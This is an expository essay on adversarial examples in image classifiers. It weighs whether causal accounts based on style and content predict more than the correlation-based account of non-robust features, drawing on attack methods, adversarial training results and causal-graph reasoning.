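# Do causal accounts of adversarial vulnerability predict more than correlation-based accounts of non-robust features?

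## Adversarial examples, causal graphs and what it means to predict more

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The classifiers are mostly neural networks trained on many labelled pictures to sort images into classes such as "panda" or "truck". Researchers disagree about why these networks can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail on altered copies that look the same to a person.

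Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to non-robust features, which are patterns that correlate with the label in ordinary data but that a small perturbation can flip. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, attribute it to style, meaning the hidden causes of an image that have no effect on its label, as opposed to content, which determines the label. One objection to this causal account is that "style" only renames what the correlation account already described, and the causal arrows add nothing. Assessing this objection requires concepts from the study of attacks and of causation, and a rule for deciding when one account predicts more than another.

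### One image and a limit on the change

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added faint noise to a photograph of a panda, changing no pixel value by more than 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The two images look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology review that reprints the picture.

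Researchers define "slightly" by fixing a perturbation set, the set of changes an attacker may make. It usually contains every change smaller than $\epsilon$ in a chosen norm, which is a measure of the size of a list of numbers. If $\delta$ lists the change to every pixel value, its $\ell_\infty$ norm is the size of the largest change, and its $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.

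The two norms permit quite different changes to an image. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, about 0.03, lets an attacker change all 3,072 numbers by that much at once. Such a change has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. But the $\ell_2$ limit lets an attacker change a single number by 0.5, which the $\ell_\infty$ limit forbids. A feature may therefore be robust under one perturbation set but not another, so calling a feature "non-robust" is incomplete without naming the set.

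### How an attack finds the change

Training a network relies on a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to adjust the network's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient with respect to the image. For each pixel value, it shows whether a small increase would raise the loss or lower it. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues then moves every value by the full allowance in the harmful direction:

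$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the weights and $L$ the loss.

Tiny changes have a large effect because there are many of them. Take a classifier that multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the average size of a weight is $m$, this attack shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$. The shift can therefore grow with the number of pixels even though the limit $\epsilon$ stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

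The fast method is crude because it takes only one step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as built for speed rather than for finding the smallest perturbation, and reports that many small steps do better. The standard multi-step method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly computes the gradient, takes a small step that raises the loss, and moves the image back to the nearest point in the perturbation set if the step has left it.

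### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

Adversarial training means training on the worst perturbed version of each example that an attack can find. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches the perturbation set $S$ for the change $\delta$ that gives the highest loss on each image drawn from the data distribution $D$. The outer minimum is the training, which searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. In practice, a few steps of PGD approximate the maximum, and the weights then get an ordinary update on the perturbed images. The label $y$ stays fixed when the image changes, so the formula assumes that no permitted change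 turns a picture of one thing into a picture of another.

Training with random noise protects a classifier much less than training with adversarial perturbations of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ordinary digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. The error rate was 86.2% or 90.4% after training with random noise, depending on the kind of noise, and 17.9% after adversarial training. Noise pushes about as often with the gradient as against it, so its effects mostly cancel. The 17.9% overstates the classifier's robustness, though, because training and testing used the same one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on one-step attacks with a large $\epsilon$ had no real resistance to PGD, a multi-step attack.

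Their network, trained against PGD, classified 87.3% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Under attack, it scored 56.1% against the one-step method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Because robust accuracy, meaning accuracy on inputs perturbed by an attack, varies this much with the attack, any reported figure has to state which attack was used.

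Weak attacks have led many papers to overstate the robustness of their models. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified two faults in standard PGD. It uses a fixed step size, and it maximises a loss whose gradient can vanish when a network is very confident. Scaling up a network's outputs can therefore make the gradient vanish without changing any of the network's decisions. They proposed AutoAttack, which combines two improved forms of PGD with two other kinds of attack, one of which uses no gradients and only queries the network. They ran it on over 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had claimed, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since failing to find an adversarial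 example does not prove that none exists.

Progress since then has been substantial but incomplete. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 98 CIFAR-10 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench at the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Their mean accuracy under AutoAttack is 53.44%. The best model reaches 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on unmodified images, compared with 99.5% on unmodified images for the best ordinary classifier.

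Perfect robustness may be the wrong target at this limit. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports an experiment with the 2,629 attacked test images that its best model misclassified. Every participant did at least 21% worse on them than on the originals. If people correctly classify every image the model did, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%. The sample was tiny, but the result suggests that some changes within the standard limit make images harder for people to classify, and so that the fixed label in the min-max formula is an idealisation.

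### Causal graphs

The causal account uses graphs as well as the functions and probabilities introduced so far. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob affects the gas level, the gas level and the igniter together affect the flame, and the flame affects how well the meat cooks. A missing arrow means that there is no direct effect. For example, no arrow runs from the igniter to the gas level, because pressing the igniter doesn't change the gas level.

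In such a graph, observing a variable and setting it support different inferences. A cook who observes a low flame can infer that the knob is probably on low. Suppose instead that someone leaves the knob on high but overrides the burner to produce a low flame. The meat still comes out rare, but the flame no longer carries any information about the knob. Overriding the burner is an intervention, which means setting a variable, or the mechanism that produces it, from outside. The notation $P(\text{knob} \mid do(\text{flame} = \text{low}))$ distinguishes this case from the observed one, $P(\text{knob} \mid \text{flame} = \text{low})$. On the graph, an intervention that fixes the flame deletes the arrows into the flame and leaves every other arrow in place.

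A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither causes the other. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol and also more likely to find work whether or not they enrol, so the programme would seem to help even if it had no effect.

A collider is the reverse, a common effect of two variables. The flame is one, because arrows from the gas level and from the igniter meet there. Whether the gas is on normally tells a cook nothing about whether anyone has pressed the igniter. But if there is no flame and the gas is on, nobody has pressed it. Learning the value of the common effect has tied two independent causes together. (In the graph of Zhang and colleagues the image occupies this position, between content and style.)

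These cases follow a general rule for reading independence off a graph. Two variables are independent, given what is known, if every path between them is blocked. A path can follow arrows in either direction. It is blocked if it passes through a known variable that is not a collider on that path, or through a collider when neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is known. Once the flame is known, for example, the knob's position gives no further information about the meat. Finding raw meat on the grill can make the gas and the igniter dependent, just as seeing the flame would, because the meat is downstream of the collider. Variables joined by an open path are usually correlated. Effects along two paths can cancel exactly, but researchers often assume that they do not.

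The rule cannot always recover the direction of the arrows from the data. Suppose that the programme is useless and that motivation causes both enrolment and employment. Enrolment and employment then correlate, but the correlation disappears among equally motivated people. The same pattern appears if the programme works by raising motivation, so that the arrows run from enrolment to motivation to employment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such graphs Markov equivalent, and no amount of observational data can distinguish them without further assumptions. Assigning places by lottery would distinguish them, because winners would find work more often than losers only if the programme raises motivation.

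### When one account predicts more than another

The lottery shows what a causal account can offer that a table of correlations cannot. It also suggests a test for the dispute over image classifiers. One framing predicts more than another if it meets three conditions:

1. It forbids an outcome that the other framing allows.
2. The derivation of that prediction needs an arrow, and not only a conditional probability.
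3. The outcome was not already known when its proponents put the framing forward.

If motivation causes both enrolment and employment and the programme is useless, lottery winners will do no better than losers. Someone who has only the correlations can accept either result, so the causal view meets the first condition. It meets the second because reversing the arrow between motivation and enrolment reverses the forecast. Whether it meets the third depends on whether anyone has already run the lottery. The forecast that enrolment will not predict employment among equally motivated people fails the second condition, because it follows from both graphs and from the frequencies alone.

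The second condition is easy to misapply to adversarial examples. Altering pixels is an intervention on the image, but predicting its effect doesn't require a causal graph of where images and labels come from, because a trained network is a known function and anyone can compute its output for the altered image. A causal account has an advantage only if its predictions depend on the arrows in that graph.

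Under the third condition, a result counts as a prediction only if the account came first. Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks trained on images with seemingly wrong labels still did well on ordinary test images. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues described their causal account as consistent with that result. This consistency counts in their favor, but they cannot claim the result as a prediction.

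Unifying old results and suggesting new methods are merits separate from predicting more. The min-max formula has both, though it contains no causal arrows. Mądry and colleagues used it to show that existing attacks approximated the inner maximum and existing defences approximated the whole problem, and it led them to train against PGD. Zhang and colleagues likewise derived a new training method from their causal graph, and remarked that it was close in spirit to existing forms of adversarial training. Such a method can raise robust accuracy even if the graph is wrong, so its success favours the causal account only if the correlation account gave reason to expect it to fail.

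## The correlation account of non-robust features

Before 2019, most research treated adversarial examples as aberrations, caused by the huge number of directions in which an image can change or by accidents of a finite training set. Ilyas and colleagues argued that many of them arise because training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier uses whatever predicts the label. Training does not favor ears and a tail over a faint pattern that no person can see if both predict the label equally well. On this view, an adversarial example contains real evidence for the wrong class, and the network fails because it has learned to use evidence that people cannot perceive.

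### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions cover two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one on the data distribution $D$. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

When the two classes are equally common, this average is the ordinary correlation coefficient between feature and label. A useful feature is also $\gamma$-robustly useful if

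$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the perturbation set and the infimum picks the change that hurts the feature most. A useful non-robust feature has a $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second test for every $\gamma \ge 0$. Failing at $\gamma = 0$ means that the attacker can make the average negative, so that the feature points on the whole to the wrong class.

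Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out what this means for linear features, which are weighted sums of pixel values. Each linear feature measures position along one direction in the space of images. If the data has standard deviation $s$ along that direction, an attacker with an $\ell_2$ limit of $\epsilon$ shifts the rescaled feature by $\epsilon/s$, so its robust usefulness is $\rho - \epsilon/s$. Two features with $\rho = 0.2$ predict equally well on unmodified images, but when $\epsilon = 0.5$, one with $s = 5$ keeps a robust usefulness of 0.1, while one with $s = 1$ falls to −0.3.

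Goh then looked for such features in CIFAR-10's photographs of trucks and frogs. Among the main directions of variation in the data, the less robust ones were also less useful, and none was clearly both useful and non-robust. But he could build such a feature by adding together many weak, non-robust directions. A useful non-robust feature may therefore be a sum of many weak signals, which would help explain why people can't point to it in a picture.

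### Why ordinary training ignores the difference

In this framework a classifier computes a weighted sum of features and reports its sign. Ilyas and colleagues use the simplest loss that rewards agreement with the label, and it splits into one term per feature:

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[y\Big(b + \sum_f w_f f(x)\Big)\Big] = -b\,\mathbb{E}[y] - \sum_f w_f\,\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$$

Here $w_f$ is the weight on feature $f$ and $b$ is a constant. Each feature enters the formula only through its usefulness. One more unit of weight on either of the two features above lowers the loss by 0.2, even though one of them is fragile. Real networks use other losses, but those don't contain a term for perturbations either.

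Adversarial training changes this calculation because the loss then depends on the worst permitted change to the input. If the classifier used only the fragile feature, a unit of weight on it would now raise the loss by 0.3. Adversarial training therefore pushes the classifier away from combinations of features that are useful but not robust.

### Removing non-robust features from a dataset

If only robust features were useful in some training set, ordinary training on it should produce a robust classifier. Nobody can edit features directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build such a set. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they recorded the activations in the network's last layer before the output. They then took a different training image, chosen at random, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same activations. They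 added the result to the new set with the first image's label. The starting image had nothing to do with that label, so any feature the robust network ignores should be useless in the new set.

They trained a new network on this robustified set in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they built a second set by the same procedure but used an ordinary network as the filter.

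| Training method and data | Unmodified test images | $\ell_2$ attack, $\epsilon = 0.25$ | $\ell_2$ attack, $\epsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robustified set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

This rules out the idea that ordinary training produces a fragile network whatever the data. With a standard architecture and optimiser, changing only the images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%. The control shows that the filtering procedure itself was not the source of the robustness.

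The gap between 48% and the 82% from adversarial training is harder to explain. Part of it comes from the mismatch between filtered training images and unfiltered test images, since the network reached 62% under the same attack on a filtered test set. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap at the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, where a network trained on their robustified set scored 2.0% and an adversarially trained one 61.6%. Most successful attacks at that limit also affected separately trained copies of the network. Crawford and colleagues infer that the network had built new non-robust features from the filtered images. If so, a dataset does not determine which features a network learns from it, and the filter removes fewer fragile features than intended.

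### Learning from images that look mislabelled

To show that non-robust features are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues built two training sets in which nothing else predicts the label. They trained an ordinary network, picked a target class for every training image, and ran 100 steps of PGD to find a small perturbation that made the network classify the image as the target. They then labeled each perturbed image with its target class, so a photograph that still looked like a dog might be labeled "truck". In the random-label set, they chose each target at random. In the permuted-label set, they used the next class in a fixed order, so all images of one class received the same wrong label.

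Finally, they trained new networks on these sets in the ordinary way and tested them on unmodified images with correct labels. They did this for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, which groups larger photographs into nine kinds of animal.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Permuted target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

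The columns aren't directly comparable, because Restricted ImageNet's classes are very unequal in size and more than half of its underlying categories are dog breeds. On CIFAR-10, guessing gives 10% accuracy.

The random-label result counts against the view that perturbations exploit only quirks of one trained network. If the original network had relied on a pattern that happened to fit its training images but does not predict the class of new ones, PGD would use that pattern, and a second network would learn it and fail on real photographs. The second network scored 63.3% on them, so the perturbations must contain patterns that predict the class of ordinary images.

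The permuted-label set is a harder test because the visible content of each image perfectly predicts a wrong training label, the class after the correct one. A network that relied on visible content would give test images these shifted labels and score close to zero on the correct ones, well below chance. The trained network agreed with the correct labels on 43.7% of test images and with the shifted labels on 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues repeated the construction with an adversarially trained network as the target of the attack, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. The effect therefore requires perturbations from a network that uses non-robust features, since small perturbations and false labels alone did not produce it.

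Others have reproduced the basic finding, with varying strength. Crawford and colleagues report CIFAR-10 accuracy of 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with permuted labels. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, ran the permuted version with a smaller network and larger perturbations. With $\ell_2$ attacks, 33.2% of the network's answers matched the correct labels and 27.3% matched the shifted ones. With $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 23.7% matched the correct labels and 40.4% the shifted ones. The finding that non-robust features suffice for better-than-chance accuracy seems secure, but whether networks prefer them to robust features when the two conflict depends on the set-up.

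These results could also be explained by distillation, in which the second network recovers the first from a large sample of its answers. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second can't be copying weights. If it copies features instead, those features must be useful on real images, or the copy would fail on them. I find no gap in the argument that the features are useful, but it leaves open whether they are also non-robust.

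### How much robust features leak

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the random-label result could come from robust features. This could happen because a perturbation too small to reverse a robust feature can still shift it slightly. Suppose a feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can move it by at most 0.1. After random relabelling, the feature is uncorrelated with the new label. If the attack then moves it by 0.1 towards each image's target, it becomes weakly correlated with that label, and a network can amplify a weak but consistent signal.

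To measure the leak, Goh took ten linear features from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. He could prove these features were robust because they are linear, so he did not have to infer it from failed attacks. He then trained a linear classifier on only these features, using each relabelled set, and tested it on ordinary images. Its accuracy was 23.5% after training on the random-label set and 6.81% after the permuted-label set.

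Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but 87.9% is the figure for Restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. After subtracting the 10% expected from guessing, his features account for 13.5 of 53.3 points, or about a quarter. This is a lower bound, because a robust network with nonlinear features could extract more. The random-label result on its own is therefore weak evidence for the account.

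The permuted-label result holds up much better. A robust feature that is firmly tied to the old class stays tied to it after a small perturbation, so it leads the new network to the wrong answer. Accuracy from robust features should then fall below chance, and Goh found 6.81%. He concluded that non-robust features plausibly drive most of the accuracy in that experiment, and Engstrom and colleagues say they designed the permuted set partly to exclude leakage. The correlation account should therefore rest on the 43.7% accuracy from the permuted set.

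### The experiment on medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five MedMNIST datasets of small medical images: PathMNIST (tissue slides), PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), OctMNIST (retinal scans), OrganSMNIST (CT slices) and BreastMNIST (ultrasound). They perturbed each correctly classified training image towards a random target class within an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255, gave it the target label, and trained a new network on these relabelled images. They report balanced accuracy, which averages over classes so that common diagnoses do not dominate.

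The new networks beat chance on all five datasets. On PathMNIST they reached 59.24%, where guessing gives 11%, and on PneumoniaMNIST 81.62%, where guessing gives 50%. Doubling the limit to 8/255 changed individual scores but not the pattern. Non-robust features evidently also occur outside photographs of animals and vehicles. But the experiment used random targets, and Goh showed that this design can leak robust features, so some of the accuracy may come from them.

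They also trained robust networks, using a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. Accuracy on clean images fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST. Under AutoAttack, the robust networks kept between 57% and 74% accuracy, depending on the dataset, while the ordinary ones fell to almost zero. Mouton and colleagues interpret the lost accuracy as the contribution of non-robust features. This is reasonable, but adversarial training is also a harder optimisation problem, and some of the loss may be unrelated to which features are available.

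When the test images were corrupted with noise, blur, altered contrast and similar damage, the ranking reversed on four of the five datasets, all except PneumoniaMNIST. The ordinary network scored 24.89% on PathMNIST and the robust one 45.78%. On OctMNIST the scores were 27.72% and 60.90%. The definition of a non-robust feature covers only worst-case changes within the perturbation set, so it does not imply that such features fail under blur. They apparently do, but the evidence for this separate finding is limited because the corruptions were artificial and the training did not include them.

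### Vulnerability as a mismatch between two distances

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a problem simple enough to solve mathematically. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs in each class follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_*, \Sigma_*)$$

The positive class is centred at $\mu_*$ and the negative class at $-\mu_*$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$ describes how much inputs vary around their centre in each direction. A learner that fits these quantities by maximum likelihood classifies an input by the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The inverse covariance gives large weights to directions in which inputs of one class hardly vary, since even a small gap between the centres is a reliable signal there.

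In an example with two directions, the class centres lie at (1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2), and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.1. The centres are much closer together along the second direction, but it alone classifies 97.7% of inputs correctly, against 84% for the first. The learner gives the second direction 20 times the weight of the first and classifies 98.7% correctly. An $\ell_2$ step of 0.25 is then enough to move an input from the centre of one class across the boundary. A classifier that used only the first direction would require a step of 1.

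The learner in effect measures length by the Mahalanobis distance, which divides movement in each direction by the spread of the data there. A step of 0.25 along the second direction is two and a half standard deviations, which is long by that measure but short in the attacker's $\ell_2$ norm. Non-robust features exist where the two measures differ.

The paper makes this exact for an attacker who pays a penalty, set by a constant $C$, for larger changes. Such an attacker raises the loss by

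$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{C\sigma_i}{C\sigma_i - 1}\right)^2 - d$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the variance of the data in direction $i$, $d$ is the number of directions and $C$ exceeds the inverse of the smallest variance. Each term is close to 1 when the variance is large and grows without limit as the variance falls towards $1/C$. For a fixed total variance the sum is smallest when all the variances are equal, which is when the two measures of length agree up to scale. The class centres don't appear in the formula. It describes how badly an attacker can spoil the fit of the model, which is not quite the same as how many labels the attacker can change.

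Adversarial training in this setting leaves the centres alone and replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $1/\lambda$ is zero without an attacker and grows with the attacker's limit. The effect is to pretend that the data vary more than they do, which matters most in directions where they vary least. If $1/\lambda$ is 0.1 in the example, the ratio of the weights drops from 20 to about 1.7. The step needed to cross the boundary from a class centre rises from 0.25 to 0.67, and accuracy on unmodified inputs falls from 98.7% to about 91%.

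That loss of accuracy can sometimes be avoided. Ilyas and colleagues give another two-dimensional example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate and fragile.

### Where the account is incomplete

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* argues that useful non-robust features exist and cause at least some adversarial vulnerability, so fixing bugs will not remove all of it. This is a weaker claim than the title suggests. Engstrom and colleagues say they are not claiming that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that they result purely from the dataset.

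Some adversarial examples are bugs in the network and don't exploit non-robust features. Nakkiran made perturbations that fool one network, but a new network trained on the perturbed images learns almost nothing about real ones. He also trained a network to tell all-black from all-white images, with some pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier for this task withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. The network memorised the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 per pixel then changed its prediction on almost every test image. The data had no fragile feature that could explain this, which leaves overfitting as the cause.

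How common such cases are depends on the size of the attack. Crawford and colleagues compared the outputs of four retrained copies of a network on an image before and after an attack on the original network. They call the adversarial example a bug if the copies' outputs hardly change. On CIFAR-10, about 40% of successful attacks at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 3/255 changed the copies' output by less than a tenth of the normal difference between the two classes. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. This measure is valid only if features of the data are whatever retrained copies share, which is plausible but close to the question in dispute. If so, non-robust features account for nearly all the success of ordinary gradient attacks at the standard limit of 8/255, and bugs account for a good part of it at smaller limits.

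The definition of a useful non-robust feature is too broad. Goh mixed a robust useful feature with a fragile useless one. The mixture correlates with the label because of the robust part, and an attacker can reverse that correlation through the fragile part. It therefore meets the definition, although neither part is both predictive and fragile. Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition vacuous, since every data distribution has features that satisfy it.

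Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition includes the mixtures but argue that their experiment rules them out. In the permuted-label set, an attack on a mixture would change only its useless part. The robust part would still indicate the old class, so a new network would learn the wrong association and fail on the original test set. The network they trained did not fail. The experiment is therefore evidence for a narrower class of features than the definition covers, and nobody in that exchange offered a definition of that class.

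Usefulness may also depend on the kind of learner. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features lose most of their usefulness in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches. They call such features shortcuts tied to one way of training. This is consistent with the definition, which requires only correlation with the label, but it makes it harder to think of non-robust features as part of what an image contains for any learner, like fur or wheels.

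Correlation is an average, so a feature whose correlation with the label is well below 1 must point to the wrong label on some images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for unmodified ImageNet photographs on which non-robust features mislead. For one standard architecture, the ordinary network was wrong and the robust one right on 4.28% of 50,000 images, while the reverse held for 10%. Blurring away fine detail corrected the ordinary network's answer on up to 31.8% of the first group. Some improvement was inevitable, because the network had got all of those images wrong to begin with. The result is consistent with the correlation account, which allows for such exceptions.

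### What the account predicts without arrows

The relabelling experiments tested real predictions. If all adversarial examples came from overfitting, networks trained on the permuted-label set should have done no better than chance on correct labels, and nobody had reported a better result before Ilyas and colleagues tried it. These predictions follow from only the correlations between features and labels, with and without an attacker.

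The correlation account also explains several findings that researchers already knew. Networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features, so an attack on one should often work on another. Robust training should need more examples, because it discards part of the information in each image. It should also reduce accuracy wherever the discarded features carried information that the robust ones lack.

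Ilyas and colleagues expect random noise in training to damage non-robust features the most and so to discourage their use. But in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, random noise of $\ell_2$ length $\epsilon$ typically moves the image by only about $\epsilon/55$ along any particular direction, while an attacker can apply all of $\epsilon$ in that direction. The account therefore predicts that noise will protect a network only if it is many times larger than the perturbations the network is meant to resist. The digit experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which training on noise hardly helped, need not contradict this account.

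The account also makes predictions about the choice of perturbation set. A network trained against one kind of attack should still rely on features that another kind can reverse. Rescaling the data to vary more along a useful direction, while keeping the attacker's limit fixed, should make the feature along that direction more robust.

The account also predicts that a model's reliance on a feature does not depend on how the feature's correlation with the label arose. Only a feature's usefulness and robustness enter the ordinary and adversarial training losses, and neither depends on the source of the correlation. Suppose the texture of an animal's fur and the texture of the grass behind it predict the label equally well, overlap equally with the other features, and are equally easy to reverse. Ordinary training should then rely on both equally, and adversarial training should abandon both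 equally.

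## The causal account of reliance on style

On the causal account, fur and grass differ even if they predict the label equally well, because the grass does not affect which animal a photograph shows. Two groups published versions of the account in 2021, with different causal graphs.

### The charge of circularity

Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, begin by calling the correlation account circular. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a network's adversarial vulnerability to its use of non-robust features, but they define those features as the ones adversarial perturbations can reverse. Tang and colleagues want a definition of robustness that does not mention perturbations.

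The charge is about half right. A network that used only non-robust features would be vulnerable by definition. But the definition doesn't guarantee that such features predict the labels of ordinary images, and accuracy in the permuted-label experiment could have been no better than chance. For linear features, the definition doesn't require an attack, since Goh's formula gives their robustness directly. The correlation account lacks a description of the non-robust features in real photographs that someone could write down before running an attack. A definition that supplied one would be an improvement, because attacks could then prove it wrong.

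Both causal papers propose to define the features by the origin of their correlation with the label.

### Content and style as separate causes of the image

The graph of Zhang and colleagues has these arrows:

$$C \to X \leftarrow S, \qquad C \to Y, \qquad (X, Y, \theta) \to E, \qquad (X, E) \to \tilde{X}$$

Content $C$ and style $S$ are independent causes of the natural image $X$, and only content causes the label $Y$. The perturbation $E$ depends on the image, the label and the weights $\theta$ of the attacked network, because a typical attacker uses all three. Adding $E$ to $X$ gives the perturbed image $\tilde{X}$. Without the arrow from $\theta$ to $E$, the graph describes a black-box attack, in which the attacker has no access to the network's weights. Without the arrow from $X$ to $E$, it describes a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image.

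Zhang and colleagues drew the graph from background knowledge, because methods that infer graphs from data work poorly on data as high-dimensional as images. They grouped every cause of the image other than content into a single variable, $S$. The arrows around $C$ and $S$ are therefore assumptions that images alone cannot confirm.

In this graph, an attack is an intervention on $E$. The intervention $do(E = 0)$ gives clean data. Replacing the mechanism that produces $E$ with an attacker's search for the worst perturbation gives the "adversarial distribution". Clean and attacked images come from the same graph and differ only in the mechanism that produces $E$.

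The causal explanation of vulnerability starts from the collider at $X$. Suppose an image has one pixel, whose brightness is content plus style. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label equals the content. On its own, style carries no information about the label. But if the brightness is 1, style determines the label, because style 1 implies content 0 and style 0 implies content 1. Knowing the image opens the path $S \to X \leftarrow C \to Y$, so style and label correlate although neither affects the other. A network can fit this association, and it will score well on test images as long as the association is the same there.

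The next step asks what an attack changes. For natural images,

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid X)\, P(Y \mid X, s)$$

and the same equation holds for attacked images, with $\tilde{X}$ in place of $X$ and $P_\theta$ in place of $P$. The first factor describes which styles go with an image, and the second which labels go with it once the style is fixed. An attack has to alter at least one of them. Altering the first means changing textures, viewpoints or whole settings. Zhang and colleagues set this aside because they consider only perturbations within a small norm limit, where drastic changes of style hardly occur. That leaves the second factor. Style keeps almost the same value, while its association with the label, given the image, changes drastically.

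Suppose a faint pattern in photographs with grass usually accompanies dogs. An attacker adds the pattern to photographs of cats on grass. Many of the grassy images with the pattern now show cats, but a network that relies on the old frequencies classifies them as dogs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability arises because networks focus too much on correlations between labels and style. Their defence therefore trains a network to keep this association the same with and without an attack.

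This argument explains why a model with high test accuracy can still fail, since the test images share the training images' associations. It also describes two kinds of failure with one equation, in which photographs from an unfamiliar place change the first factor and small attacks change the second. The definition of style also meets the demand for independence, because it refers to the label's causes and does not mention a norm or an attacker.

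The step from the equation to style is the weak point, because the equation is an identity and would hold with any other variable in place of $s$. The conclusion therefore depends on assuming that small perturbations leave content unchanged and that a network misled by them was using style. The faint pattern in the example could just as well come from the dogs' fur.

### A common cause of image and label

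Tang and colleagues use a different graph, in which a confounder affects both the image and $Y$, which stands for the prediction. They call the confounder $C$, but here it is $Z$, to keep it apart from content:

$$X \leftarrow Z \to Y, \qquad X \to Y$$

A robust model should learn only the direct arrow from image to prediction. A non-robust digit classifier might instead count vertical edges. Images of the digit 1 contain many vertical edges, so counting them works, but adding a few edges to another digit is much easier than redrawing it.

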